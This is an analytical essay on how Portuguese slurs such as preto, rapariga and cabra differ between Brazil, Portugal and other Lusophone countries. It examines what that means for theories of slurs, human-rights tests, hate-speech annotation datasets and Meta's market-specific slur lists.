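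The theory is easy to extend to several countries because a prohibition can apply in one place and not in another. *Preto* could be banned in Lisbon but not in the student's home town. The student would then have broken the rule, but her ignorance may reduce the penalty, as it may for a driver who misses a speed limit abroad. The woman in Porto has broken no ban that applies where she lives.

A company's slur list is also a prohibition, so it matters who counts as an authority. In January 2024, Meta listed the Kenyan word *tugeges* as a slur, defining it as "retarded Kikuyu", a reference to Kenya's largest ethnic group. It removed the word in July 2025, after questions from the Oversight Board. If Meta's ban were enough to make a word a slur, Meta could never list a word by mistake. The theory that prohibition makes a word a slur is more plausible if the ban has to come from the people the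 word names.

*Slurs, synonymy, and taboo* (2022) reports that few philosophers have accepted the prohibition theory, and modifies it by making the taboo part of the word's conventional meaning. Lepore has also changed position, and in the lecture *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (2022) traces the offence to negative associations that particular pronunciations or spellings of a slur trigger. If that is right, an accent from Portugal might keep *rapariga* from sounding like the Brazilian insult, though the two look identical in writing. Antony replies that a pronunciation offends only because people recognise a particular word in it.

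Nunberg's own theory explains *preto* better than the others do. It holds that a slur belongs to a particular group's way of naming people, and that a speaker who uses it instead of the expected word signals an affiliation with that group. For example, Gaelic speakers in the eighteenth century mostly disliked the English, but *Sassenach* was their only word for an English person, and they could use it even in praise. It became derogatory when English-speaking Scots and Irish adopted it, because they could have said "Englishman". Saying that the Sassenach had always treated people decently might be sincere in Irish but would sound sarcastic in English.

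To judge the student, a moderator would ask which word she normally uses. If it is *preto*, she hasn't chosen it over another word or taken a side. A person from Lisbon who normally writes *negro* but switches to *preto* has made a pointed choice. The same sentence can be a description from the student and a slur from the person from Lisbon, so the moderator needs to know the writer's national variety of Portuguese.

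The theory doesn't apply to *rapariga* in the same way. Nunberg treats words like "slut" separately because they condemn an individual as part of their meaning. *Rapariga* in its Brazilian sense is one of these words, so the first theory is good enough for it.

The student's defence has to rest on Brazilian usage, not her own feelings. American hipsters in the 1950s and 1960s called Black people "spades" and thought it affectionate, but many Black people found it condescending. Nunberg argues that nobody can defend a slur by appealing to what it means to them. By the same reasoning, the student's excuse gets weaker the longer she lives in Lisbon.

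Bolinger considers speakers who don't know that a word is a slur. When people call a remark offensive, they may mean that someone took offence, that doing so was reasonable given what the hearer knew, or that the remark morally warranted it. On Bolinger's account, using a slur signals contempt when the speaker freely chose the word, knowing that it had hostile associations and that another word didn't. An ignorant speaker hasn't morally warranted the offence, but a hearer who assumes that the speaker knew isn't being oversensitive. The lecturer could reasonably be hurt even though the student did nothing blameworthy.

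Ignorance does not excuse people who ought to have known that a word was offensive, and Bolinger says this applies most often to public figures. A Brazilian diplomat in Lisbon would deserve less patience than a student in her first week there.

A platform can easily confuse the harm a post does with the guilt of its author. When Meta removed the comment containing *tugeges*, it also added a strike to the user's account. Bolinger's distinction is a good reason to decide separately whether to remove a post and whether to penalize its author. A platform could ask the student to reword her post, or even hide it in Portugal, without treating her as an offender.

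### A common floor from human rights law

Companies that don't want to adopt any one country's norms can turn to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The article protects freedom of expression and limits how states may restrict it. It doesn't bind companies directly, but Meta announced in 2021 that it would respect human rights under the UN's principles for business. The Oversight Board therefore applies the Article 19 test to Meta's decisions.

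The committee of experts that monitors the treaty explains the test in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011). Protection extends even to expression that people may find deeply offensive. Anyone who wants to restrict it has to meet four requirements:

- **Legality:** The rule must be public and precise enough for people to follow, and it must not give those who enforce it unlimited discretion.
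- **Legitimate aim:** The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. No other aim is acceptable.
- **Necessity:** The restriction must be necessary for that aim. A state has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.
- **Proportionality:** The restriction must be the least intrusive measure that would work, and it must not be excessive in relation to the interest it protects.

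Preventing offence is not in itself a legitimate aim for restricting speech. To justify removing the comment posted from Porto, a platform would have to show that it threatened the girl's rights, for example by sexually harassing her. A compliment from a relative does not threaten her rights. If her schoolfriends misunderstood, a note explaining that *rapariga* means "girl" in Portugal would be less intrusive than deleting the comment.

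The student's post is a harder case because protecting Black people from discrimination is a legitimate aim. Whether removal is necessary depends on how much harm the word does in Lisbon and whether asking her to reword the post would be enough. Legality also counts in her favour, because a newcomer can't be expected to obey an unpublished list for a country whose usage she is still learning. The Oversight Board complained that users couldn't find out how Meta chose the words on its slur lists.

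Critics can object that these requirements are too general to settle disputes about words. Two panels could accept all four and still reach different decisions about *preto* because they disagree about how harmful it is. The Board's decisions give this objection some support. In the South African case, the Board relied on the word's force in South Africa. In the Arabic case, the post explained several insults for effeminate men, with the stated aim of reclaiming them. The Board decided that removal was unnecessary because Meta's policy allowed such uses. It also found that deleting all ten pictures would be disproportionate even if one had broken the rules.

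None of this determined where the words were slurs. After the Board took the case, Meta reviewed *zamel*, one of the words in the post, and removed it from its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, the western part of North Africa.

Article 19 still helps in choosing among the seven rules, though it can't settle a word's status. The Human Rights Committee says that restrictions to protect morals must not be based only on a single tradition. The Committee was writing about states, but the same reasoning counts against letting one country's taboo remove a word everywhere, and against deciding by headcount, since Brazil would always win.

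A rule that removes content only if every country objects fails for the opposite reason. The rights of others include the rights of people targeted as members of a community, who need protection even if the word is harmless elsewhere. Article 20 of the same treaty also requires states to prohibit incitement to racial hatred. A call to attack Black people in Lisbon shouldn't stay up just because it uses a word that sounds mild in Maputo.

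### Relativists and universalists

A relativist would say that *rapariga* is offensive in Recife and inoffensive in Porto, and that there is no further fact about which city is right. This seems correct for a word with two meanings. But it doesn't help a platform decide how to treat a comment written in one city and read in the other, because both cities' norms apply.

Relativists who defer to each country's norms also tend to treat the majority's view as the whole country's. Many Americans objected to the Redskins' name, for example, while others thought it respectful. And relativists who tell outsiders to respect local norms are proposing a rule for everyone, which they need to justify by more than local custom.

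The Human Rights Committee gives local feeling little weight by itself. It rejects restrictions that rest on traditional or religious customary law. It also refuses to apply a "margin of appreciation", the latitude that some courts give national authorities to judge what their society needs. A government has to demonstrate a specific threat to justify a restriction, even when its citizens are shocked.

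Contempt for people because of their race is wrong everywhere. Even if the same standard should therefore apply everywhere, as a universalist would argue, it doesn't require the same list of offensive words in each country. For example, people in every Portuguese-speaking country may think they should address strangers politely, but *você* ("you") is an ordinary way to do so in most of Brazil and can sound rude in Portugal.

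A supposedly global standard may also just be the standard of the people who wrote it. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists who worked on detecting harmful content or building language tools in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. One Swahili researcher said that Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic language, applied an "American scale" to Kenya. The researcher said that Americans casually call a friend "dawg", which would be disrespectful in Kenya. Calling someone fat is an insult in America, but in Africa fatness can suggest beauty and wealth.

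These examples come from one interview, so they don't show how often the tool made such mistakes. "Africa" is also a very broad generalisation. But the examples do illustrate the problem with a single standard, and a Portuguese standard written in São Paulo could fail in Luanda for the same reason.

A more defensible policy prohibits the same kinds of attack everywhere but lets the words vary. A company could ban racial attacks in every country, then ask the people a post describes whether a word amounts to one where they live. It could judge the author separately, by what they should have known. The comment from Porto would stay up, perhaps with a note for readers in Recife, because a compliment to a girl isn't an attack. If Black people in Lisbon do find *preto* insulting, the company would ask the student to reword her post but wouldn't give her a strike.

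### Countries are crude units

Even this arrangement depends on knowing which community someone belongs to, and nationality is only a rough guide. The student is a Brazilian living in Portugal, and she may write one post for her family and the next for her classmates. The lecturer is Portuguese, but a mostly white Portuguese panel would leave out the people best placed to judge *preto*.

The same applies to *tugeges*. The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group but a minority of its population, so in a national vote most voters would be people the word doesn't name. The Oversight Board told Meta to regularly consult minorities targeted by slurs, for each country and culture. The area whose norms should decide may also be larger or smaller than a country. Meta's list for *zamel* covers a region of several countries, while the insulting sense of *rapariga* is concentrated in one part of Brazil.

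Members of the targeted group may disagree too, especially about reclaimed slurs. The person who posted the Arabic insults had been abused with one of them and wanted to take away its power. One concern raised in the Board's discussions with free expression and LGBT rights organisations was that nobody can declare a slur reclaimed for everyone, because some people will still hear it as an insult whatever the speaker intends. Nunberg's theory helps explain this, since it holds that a defiant or ironic use is effective because listeners still recognise the hostile attitudes behind the word.

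Suppose one Brazilian lesbian calls herself *sapatão* and another can't bear the word. Both know what it is like to be its target, and a poll of Brazilian lesbians wouldn't make either of them wrong. The second woman's objection is a good reason to remove the word when a stranger uses it against her, but not to delete it from the first woman's profile.

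## Collecting judgments of offensiveness country by country

A company may decide that Black people in Lisbon should judge how hostile *preto* is, but someone must collect their judgments before a classifier can learn from them. Researchers usually choose texts, recruit annotators, tell them what counts as offensive, and combine their answers into one label for each text. One country's norms can influence any of these steps. That influence is hard to notice afterwards because the finished dataset may contain only the texts and their labels, so a developer who downloads it can't tell whether the annotators who marked a text offensive grew up in Recife or Porto.

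This would matter little if annotators disagreed only as individuals, because a large enough panel from any country would then give the same labels. Two large studies in English tested whether an annotator's country affects the labels.

### How much the country matters

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 posts. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American dataset and collected the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each country except the United States, using words that local people had suggested. Five annotators from each country labeled every post as hate or not hate, and the majority decided the country's label.

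The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. One country's label differed from the other four on another 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18.3%. On average, two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Two groups of five people will disagree about some posts even if everyone is from the same town. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 answers to each post, drew two groups of five at random, and checked how often the groups' majorities agreed. They repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Agreement between two countries was on average about 2.6 standard deviations lower. Between Singapore and South Africa it was 8.4 lower, a gap that chance would practically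 never produce.

The effect looks smaller in percentage points. Random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts and pairs of countries on about 21%, so grouping people by country added roughly two points of disagreement on average and seven for the most distant pair. This comparison probably understates the difference, because the random groups mixed people from all five countries. A fairer baseline would compare two separate groups from the same country, such as Australia, but five annotators per country are too few for that.

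Singapore's labels differed most from the others, but its annotators came from a different recruitment platform than the other countries' annotators, which may account for some of the gap.

Countries disagreed more about local material. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from the American dataset but only 76.2% of the newly collected ones. One Australian post used a slur for Aboriginal people. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa called it hateful, while majorities in Singapore and the United States did not. A British post used *pikey*, a slur for Travellers and Roma, and majorities in every country except Australia called it hateful.

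*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) covered more countries, with 4,309 participants in 21 countries. Each participant rated a few dozen social media comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" (0) to "extremely offensive". Average ratings were above 1.2 in Brazil, Egypt, India and Argentina, and below 0.6 in China. Age may explain part of China's low average, since two-thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50, a larger share than in any other country.

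All the comments were in English, and participants had to report that they read and wrote it well. The 237 Brazilian raters were judging insults in a foreign language, and they were probably better educated than most Brazilians. Brazil's high average therefore doesn't show that Brazilians are easily offended in Portuguese. Brazil was also the only Portuguese-speaking country in the study. Raters from different countries may use the same scale differently, so a company that pools their scores without checking for this could conclude that a set of posts is abusive when the raters were just strict.

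Davani and colleagues also found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions of the world for 0.7%, so where someone lives predicts little about how strict they are.

These percentages describe how strict people are on average across many comments, so they don't show that a Brazilian panel can stand in for panels from other countries. Suppose Brazilians object to *rapariga* and accept *cabra*, while the Portuguese do the reverse. The two countries could have the same average strictness, and country would then explain none of the variation in it, but a moderator who used one country's panel for both would misjudge both words in the other. The extra disagreement over local posts in the five-country study suggests that such differences are common enough to matter.

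### Choosing the texts

Most posts aren't abusive, so annotators given a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Researchers usually search for likely abuse instead, using words that come from particular countries.

Fortuna, Rocha da Silva and colleagues (2019) built one of the earliest Portuguese datasets, described in *A Hierarchically-Labeled Portuguese Hate Speech Dataset*, by searching Twitter with 19 keywords and ten hashtags and collecting posts from 29 accounts. The keywords included *fufas*, a slur for lesbians in Portugal, and *sapatão*, its Brazilian counterpart. They kept tweets that Twitter classed as Portuguese, took at most 200 from each search, and ended up with 5,668. The collection mixes European and Brazilian Portuguese. It could include an insult used only in Luanda by chance, but the searches did not target such insults.

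Brazilian teams have looked for offensive language within Brazil. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (Leite, Silva and colleagues, 2020) presents ToLD-Br, a dataset of 21,000 tweets. The team found 60% of them with keywords such as *nordestino* ("Northeasterner"). The rest came from tweets mentioning about 50 well-known people, including the footballer Neymar and Jair Bolsonaro, then president. Following famous people helps catch insults missing from a keyword list, but those insults come from people who argue about Brazilian celebrities. *HateBR* (Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) uses 7,000 comments from the Instagram accounts of six Brazilian politicians.

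In Portugal, researchers have concentrated on abuse of particular minorities. *The expression of hate speech against Afro-descendant, Roma, and LGBTQ+ communities*, from the Lisbon research institute INESC-ID, describes CO-HATE, a 2023 dataset of 20,590 YouTube comments by more than 8,000 users. *Unpacking online hate speech in Portuguese social media* (Guerra, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes two larger collections that also cover migrants. The first has 24,739 YouTube comments, gathered by starting from videos that associations representing these communities had pointed out. The second has 29,758 tweets from conversations that began in Portugal.

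The search used to collect tweets can settle a question of offensiveness before any annotator sees them. Guerra and colleagues collected every tweet in their search that contained an unambiguous word such as *cigano* ("Roma"). They treated *preto* as ambiguous, explaining that it can be either the colour black or a racial slur, and collected a tweet containing it only if an offensive term also appeared. Their explanation omits the inoffensive use of *preto* for a person, as when the Brazilian student calls her teacher *aquele preto* without intending an insult.

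Their explanation supports the assumption that *preto* is harsh in Portugal when applied to a person, but it is the view of Portuguese researchers, not a survey of Black people in Lisbon. The search also selected only hostile-looking uses of *preto*, though replies in the same conversations may include friendly or neutral ones. A classifier trained on these tweets could learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse, and a Brazilian in Lisbon would then have her post removed because of how the tweets were selected.

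Countries can also be missing from a language's data altogether. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. For English, Arabic and Spanish, they used location tags and user profiles to work out where the tweets' authors lived, then compared each country's share of the authors with its share of the language's speakers.

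| Language | Countries with most of the authors | Examples of under-represented countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

A single team can cause an imbalance like this. Jordan leads in the Arabic data largely because one group collected about 400,000 tweets from users in Jordanian cities. Much of the Spanish result comes from a dataset compiled by searching for Chilean slang. Both teams wanted data about one country, and neither was wrong to collect it, but it causes harm when someone later uses the combined data to represent Arabic or Spanish as a whole. The figures for English are the least certain, because Tonneau and colleagues could locate the writers of only 8% of the English posts, compared with 52% of the Arabic and 27% of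 the Spanish ones.

The survey didn't measure country shares for Portuguese, but its list of datasets allows a rough estimate. Three Brazilian datasets, ToLD-Br, HateBR and TuPy-E (9,367 tweets published by another team in 2023), make up about four-fifths of the survey's 46,914 Portuguese texts. That is below Brazil's share of native speakers, so Brazil isn't over-represented by the standard applied to English and Spanish.

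Sampling countries in proportion to their population is wrong for training a classifier, however, because the classifier needs enough examples from each country, even the least populous, to learn the insults used there. A proportionate sample of 46,914 texts would include about 3,300 from Angola and 900 from Mozambique, and only a fraction of those would be abusive.

The imbalance is greater among the datasets that developers can obtain. Tonneau and colleagues couldn't obtain three of the eight Portuguese datasets they looked for, and two of those three were about Portugal. A developer who used whatever was easy to download would have trained mostly on data about Brazil.

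### Recruiting the annotators

The table shows who labeled each of the main Portuguese datasets.

| Dataset | Size and source | Annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fortuna and colleagues | 5,668 tweets | 18 students, described as "Portuguese native speakers" |
| ToLD-Br (Leite and colleagues) | 21,000 tweets | 42 volunteers from one Brazilian university |
| HateBR (Vargas and colleagues) | 7,000 Instagram comments | specialists from the North and Southeast of Brazil |
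| TuPy-E (Tonneau and colleagues) | 9,367 tweets | highly educated Brazilians |
| CO-HATE (INESC-ID) | 20,590 YouTube comments | nationality not given in the institute's summary |
| Guerra and colleagues | 24,739 YouTube comments and 29,758 tweets | social psychologists and linguists, nationality not given |

"Portuguese native speakers" could mean people from Portugal or anyone who grew up speaking the language. The students were probably from Portugal, since several members of the team worked at the University of Porto, but developers shouldn't have to guess. The difference matters because the tweets came from both sides of the Atlantic.

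The students agreed very little. Agreement statistics such as kappa and alpha are 1 when annotators always agree and around 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The students scored 0.17. Fortuna and colleagues attribute this to the students' lack of expertise, and a trained researcher and a second annotator did reach 0.72 when they classified 500 of the tweets under a more detailed scheme. Unfamiliar slang is another possible cause. Someone could test this by checking whether the students agreed more about tweets written in their own country's variety.

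Annotators' region within Brazil also matters, because *rapariga* is mainly a Northeastern insult. The annotators of HateBR came from the North and Southeast. The volunteers for ToLD-Br studied or worked in São Carlos, in the southeastern state of São Paulo, although some may have grown up elsewhere. Labels from either group might do little to protect women in Northeastern cities such as Recife from this insult.

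Leite and colleagues chose their annotators more carefully than most researchers do. They picked 42 of 129 volunteers, balancing sex, sexual orientation and ethnicity as well as they could. The group had 24 women and 18 men, all between 18 and 37. Twenty-five were white, nine brown, five Black and two Asian, and one didn't say.

Even so, the panel's diversity did not give Black annotators much influence over the label of any particular tweet, because only three people labeled each one. If the tweets were assigned at random, about two-thirds had no Black annotator, and only 3% had the two or more needed to outvote the others. Counting the brown annotators as Black too raises that share to one in four.

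Recruiting annotators locally has a clear advantage when hatred is indirect. Guerra and colleagues found that 68% of the hateful YouTube comments and 79% of the hateful tweets they identified expressed hatred indirectly. One post reads *Já alguma vez viste um cigano a trabalhar?* ("Have you ever seen a Roma working?"), which contains no insult but relies on a stereotype. In another, more openly hateful post, a user wants to throw "anti-white trash" out of a helicopter and ends by cheering on someone called Mario. A Brazilian annotator would understand the threat but might not know that Mario is Mário Machado, a Portuguese neo-Nazi.

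Local knowledge doesn't guarantee agreement. The annotators in Portugal were specialists who had helped write the guidelines. They agreed well about whether a YouTube comment concerned Roma people (alpha 0.84) but barely at all about whether it contained indirect hate speech (0.18). Guerra and colleagues note that alpha can be low for rare features even when annotators mostly agree, but indirect hate speech was not rare on YouTube, where they found it in 38% of all comments.

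The specialists may also differ from the people whom the comments attack. INESC-ID reports that the CO-HATE team planned to add annotators from different social backgrounds and compare how communities judge the same comments. This would show directly whether a linguist in Lisbon and a Roma resident of the same city consider the same comments hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues list no dataset from Angola or Mozambique. Fortuna and colleagues' dataset does include a category for attacks on Angolans, which contains four tweets.

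### Saying what counts as offensive

Instructions for annotators can try to supply a norm or leave it to the annotators. Fortuna and colleagues left it to their student annotators, asking them in the guidelines whether each tweet contained hate speech in their own opinion. The guidelines included three examples, one of them a harmless remark about meat and black beans. Asking for opinions is fine, but the answers are useful only to someone who knows whose opinions they are.

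Vargas and colleagues wrote a stricter rule for HateBR. A comment counted as offensive if it contained at least one word or expression with any pejorative connotation. Two such expressions made it moderately offensive, and three, or a string of swearwords, made it highly offensive. Their annotators agreed well on whether a comment was offensive (0.75) and less well on how offensive it was (0.47).

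Annotators have to use their own knowledge to decide which words are pejorative, so the rule is less objective than counting makes it seem. In *olha aquela rapariga*, a woman from Recife might count one pejorative word and a woman from Porto none, and both would have followed the instructions. High agreement among people with similar backgrounds is weak evidence that a rule would work elsewhere, since they may share unwritten norms.

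Counting is also a poor way to measure severity. Under this rule, a comment consisting of a single homophobic slur would be rated only slightly offensive, while one with three mild insults would be rated highly offensive. HateBR has a separate label for hate speech that could still identify the slur, so a developer should not use the offensiveness level alone.

Davani and colleagues tested whether defining offensive language would bring countries' judgments closer together. They gave half their participants a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and rude or vulgar language meant to insult someone, and let the other half rely on their own ideas. The statistic that compares differences between regions with random variation was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. The definition narrowed the gap somewhat, but regions still differed significantly. This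 isn't surprising, because people need their own norms to decide what is rude or vulgar.

Lee and colleagues gave all their annotators the United Nations definition of hate speech, along with examples that annotators from every country had labeled the same way in a pilot. This was a sensible precaution, because annotators can learn a norm more effectively from examples than from definitions. Using American examples of hate would have trained Singaporeans to answer like Americans and made the countries appear to agree more than they do.

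Quality checks need the same care. Researchers often include questions with known answers to catch people who click at random. Davani and colleagues used five comments that they considered harmless, such as "Don't be so hard on yourself", and excluded anyone who rated one of them as offensive. Few people anywhere would object to that sentence. But a team in Lisbon could easily choose *a rapariga chegou atrasada* as a harmless sentence, and would then exclude attentive annotators from Recife for rating it as offensive.

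### Combining the answers

How researchers combine answers can change the data more than any other choice. Leite and colleagues show this by counting the toxic tweets in ToLD-Br under three rules for combining answers, where "toxic" covers insults and obscenity as well as hate speech.

| A tweet gets the label if | Toxic | Racist | Xenophobic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least one annotator chose it | 9,255 | 138 | 151 |
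| at least two did | 4,424 | 33 | 42 |
| all three did | 1,490 | 6 | 15 |

Of the 21,000 tweets, 44% count as toxic under the most inclusive rule, 21% under majority rule and 7% under the strictest. A majority agreed on only 33 of the 138 tweets that at least one annotator considered racist. Annotators chose among several categories, so the rest of the panel may have considered some of the other 105 insulting but not racist. Still, a developer who received only the majority labels would not know that anyone had considered those 105 tweets racist.

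For their own classifier, Leite and colleagues counted a tweet as toxic if at least one annotator judged it toxic. They reasoned that a post should be flagged if it makes anyone uncomfortable, but warned that this rule would be risky for a system that removes posts automatically. They also published every annotator's answers, so others can apply a different rule.

When annotators come from several countries, choosing between their labels can mean choosing between countries. Suppose ten people label the comment *lá vem a cabra outra vez* ("here comes the goat again") without seeing the video it was posted under. The eight Brazilians read it as a remark about a goat, while the two Portuguese recognise an insult to a woman.

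| How the answers are combined | Label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of all ten | not offensive | the comment stays up in both countries |
| Average of all ten | 0.2 | it stays up unless the threshold is very low |
| One objection is enough | offensive | it comes down in both countries |
| Separately for each country | Brazil 0 of 8, Portugal 2 of 2 | each country can have its own decision |

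Majority rule discards the two Portuguese annotators' answers from both the training data and the test data. The classifier therefore learns that the comment is harmless, and when it leaves the insult up in Lisbon, the test counts that as correct. Nobody could see the mistake from the test results. If the company also drops annotators who often disagree with the majority, it may decide that the two Portuguese are unreliable and replace them with Brazilians.

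An average shows that people disagreed but not why. A score of 0.2 could also come from ten Brazilians, two of whom were unusually strict, and lowering the threshold would then be an overreaction. Here, lowering it would protect women in Portugal but also remove jokes about goats in Brazil.

Separate labels for each country avoid both problems and let a company decide later whose norms to apply. It can count votes, defer to the target's country, or remove a comment only in countries where people object to it. Keeping only the majority label commits the company to majority rule, which it may have chosen only because that was the default in the annotation software.

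### Designing a panel

The two Portuguese answers in the example are worth keeping, but they are too few to set a rule for Portugal. Even if only 22% of people there found the comment offensive, two people chosen at random would both object about one time in twenty. Five out of five would object equally rarely if 55% of people found it offensive, and ten out of ten if 74% did. Five people per country, the number in the five-country English study, are therefore enough to show that a clear majority objects if all five do, but a three-to-two split gives very little information about the country.

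This calculation treats the annotators as a random sample, which they rarely are. Their values may differ from those of the rest of their country, for example. Davani and colleagues measured how much each participant cared about avoiding harm to others, on a scale from 1 to 5. A person one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. A company that recruited all its Portuguese annotators through a charity for victims of abuse could therefore mistake a difference in values for a difference between countries.

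Equal panels of five people from each of Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique would have to give 140,000 answers to label 7,000 comments, compared with 21,000 for a single panel of three. Most of that effort might be wasted on comments that everyone sees the same way. In the English study, the panels from all five countries agreed on over half the posts.

A cheaper plan would start with two annotators from each country, or 56,000 answers, and add a full panel for any comment that one of them finds offensive. Starting with Brazilians alone would miss the comments that most need a second country's opinion, which are those that no Brazilian finds offensive. If half of the people in Portugal object to a comment, there is still a one in four chance that neither Portuguese annotator will. Any comment with a word from the list of national differences, such as *cabra* or *preto*, should therefore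 get a full panel whatever the first annotators say.

Since country alone is too coarse, the file should also record each annotator's region, race, where they grew up and where they live now. Publishing all this about a small panel could identify people, so a company might have to release only grouped figures.

For the comment about the goat, the record would show that 0 of 8 annotators in Brazil and 2 of 2 in Portugal found it offensive, and that Portugal needs more annotators. Angola and Mozambique should be marked "not asked" until someone asks annotators there. If a programmer replaces that entry with a zero to keep the software running, the classifier will learn to treat the comment as inoffensive in both countries.

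## Keeping slur lists and sending posts to the right reviewers

A dataset can record that nobody has asked Angolans about *cabra*, but a reviewer still has to decide whether an Angolan post containing the word stays up. Large platforms give reviewers lists of words that count as slurs, and try to send each post to someone who knows the language and the region. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has explained how it does both, largely because the Oversight Board repeatedly asked. It keeps a separate slur list for each market, meaning a combination of countries and languages or dialects, so in principle it could treat a word as a slur in Portugal but not in Brazil.

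### How a word gets onto a list

The main public account of the procedure is Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), last updated on 12 August 2022 and still online in August 2026. A regional team first studies how people in its market use a word, what it means to them and how often it appears on Meta's platforms. The team may consult news articles and academic research, and must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing the word. Policy staff then check the evidence against Meta's rules.

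Meta's reply to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* (2022), describes one more step. Once the policy staff are comfortable with a new entry, public-policy and communications teams review it with local culture and government regulation in mind. These teams may know the country better than the policy staff. But people whose job includes dealing with governments also have a reason to list a word that annoys a ruling party, whether or not it attacks a protected group.

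Fifty posts are enough to show that a word has more than one use. If a team drew them at random and found 25 hostile, the true share would probably be between 36% and 64%. Even if all 50 were hostile, up to about 6% of uses could be harmless. But Meta doesn't say how the team should choose the posts or what share of them has to be hostile. *Paraíba* is both a slur for Northeasterners and the name of a Brazilian state. A random sample of posts containing it would probably be mostly about the state, while a sample of posts users had complained about could make it seem that the word is only used as a slur. Meta also doesn't say that the posts must come from every country in the market, so if Angola shared a market with Portugal, all 50 could come from Lisbon.

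Under the guidance that comes with each list, reviewers should allow a listed word when people apply it to themselves, use it with another meaning, discuss, report or condemn it, or use it in an explicitly positive way. If the context doesn't make the use clear, Meta errs towards treating the post as a violation.

Parts of the published account are out of date. The table compares it with what Meta has since told the Board, mainly in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, a December 2025 decision.

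| What Meta said | When | Does it still hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slur is an "inherently offensive" word used as an insult for a protected characteristic | August 2022 | No. The policy now covers words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" |
| A team assesses at least 50 pieces of content | August 2022 | No known change |
| Public-policy and communications teams review new entries | by June 2023 | Partly confirmed. Public-policy staff helped reconsider a Kenyan entry in 2025 |
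| Staff audit the lists every year | August 2022 | Doubtful. Meta now says the frequency depends on its resources, including regional expertise |
| Language generally counts for more than region in choosing a reviewer | August 2022 | No known change, though Meta now says every review should reach a queue with both kinds of expertise |
| A "catch all" rule handles languages that a market doesn't cover | August 2022 | No known change |

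Both definitions contain the word "inherently", which is odd when a word can be a slur in one market but not another. Meta seems to mean that the word is offensive even when it stands alone, because it told the Oversight Board that its experts separate words that are offensive "even if written on their own" from words that aren't. *Sapatão* might count as offensive on its own in Brazil, but *preto* probably wouldn't anywhere, because by itself it means the colour black. Meta would have to judge each racist use of *preto* under its other rules on hate speech.

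The change to the audits could hurt smaller countries most. If how often audits happen depends on regional expertise, a market with one overworked specialist will get fewer audits than Brazil, and its list will keep outdated words for longer. Regional and policy teams can also review a word between audits, as they did when the Board's questions led Meta to drop *tugeges*, but someone has to request the review.

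### Choosing the reviewer

Meta sorts posts into queues and assigns reviewers to each queue by language and by the kind of violation they know how to judge. The queues for its Southern Cone market, for example, take posts from Argentina, Chile, Paraguay or Uruguay that are mainly in Spanish. A "catch all" rule sends a French post from Argentina to the French markets.

This is sensible for French in Argentina, because hardly any Spanish-speaking reviewer could judge it. It is riskier for Portuguese, because a reviewer from the wrong country can read every word and still misunderstand the post. For example, a Portuguese immigrant in Luxembourg might call a neighbour *cabra* in a post. If Luxembourg's market doesn't cover Portuguese, the rule sends the post to whichever markets Meta considers most relevant for the language. A reviewer in Lisbon would recognise the word as an insult, while one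 in São Paulo would take it to mean "goat".

In its account of the lists, Meta doesn't name its Portuguese markets, so the account doesn't show whether Brazil and Portugal have separate queues or where Angolan posts go. Giving more weight to language than to region would tend to favour Brazil, because most Portuguese speakers are Brazilian. When Meta can't tell which country a post comes from, it can rely only on the language.

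Knowing exactly where a writer is doesn't settle whose norms should apply. If a Brazilian student in Lisbon writes *aquele preto é o melhor professor da faculdade*, a queue based on location would send her post to a Portuguese reviewer, but the same sentence posted on a visit home would go to a Brazilian. A company that routes posts by the writer's location is in effect choosing the norms of that place, even if the writer, the target and the readers are all from somewhere else.

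When a post in one language contains a word listed as a slur in another, Meta's software highlights the word as a possible violation in every market's queue. This could catch a Portuguese speaker who insults someone in Spanish. But the two languages share many spellings, and Meta lists *puto* as a slur for gay men in Spanish. A mother in Lisbon who writes *o meu puto faz hoje dez anos* ("my kid turns ten today") is using an ordinary Portuguese word. If the software mistook it for Spanish, a Portuguese reviewer would dismiss the warning, but a reviewer from elsewhere might not. The instruction to err towards a violation would then make a ruling against her more likely.

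### A global ban on locally listed words

In the South African case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it bans slurs worldwide but decides separately for each market which words are slurs. It also said a word on a market's list is prohibited "in that market". The Board couldn't tell from this whether Meta removes a listed word only when someone posts it in the market, whenever someone there could see it, or everywhere.

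The differences would be large for Portuguese. The table assumes, for illustration, that Meta listed *paneleiro* for Portugal only.

| Post | If the ban covers posts made in Portugal | If it covers posts seen in Portugal | If it covers all posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man in Porto calls his neighbour a *paneleiro* | removed | hidden in Portugal, visible in Brazil | removed |
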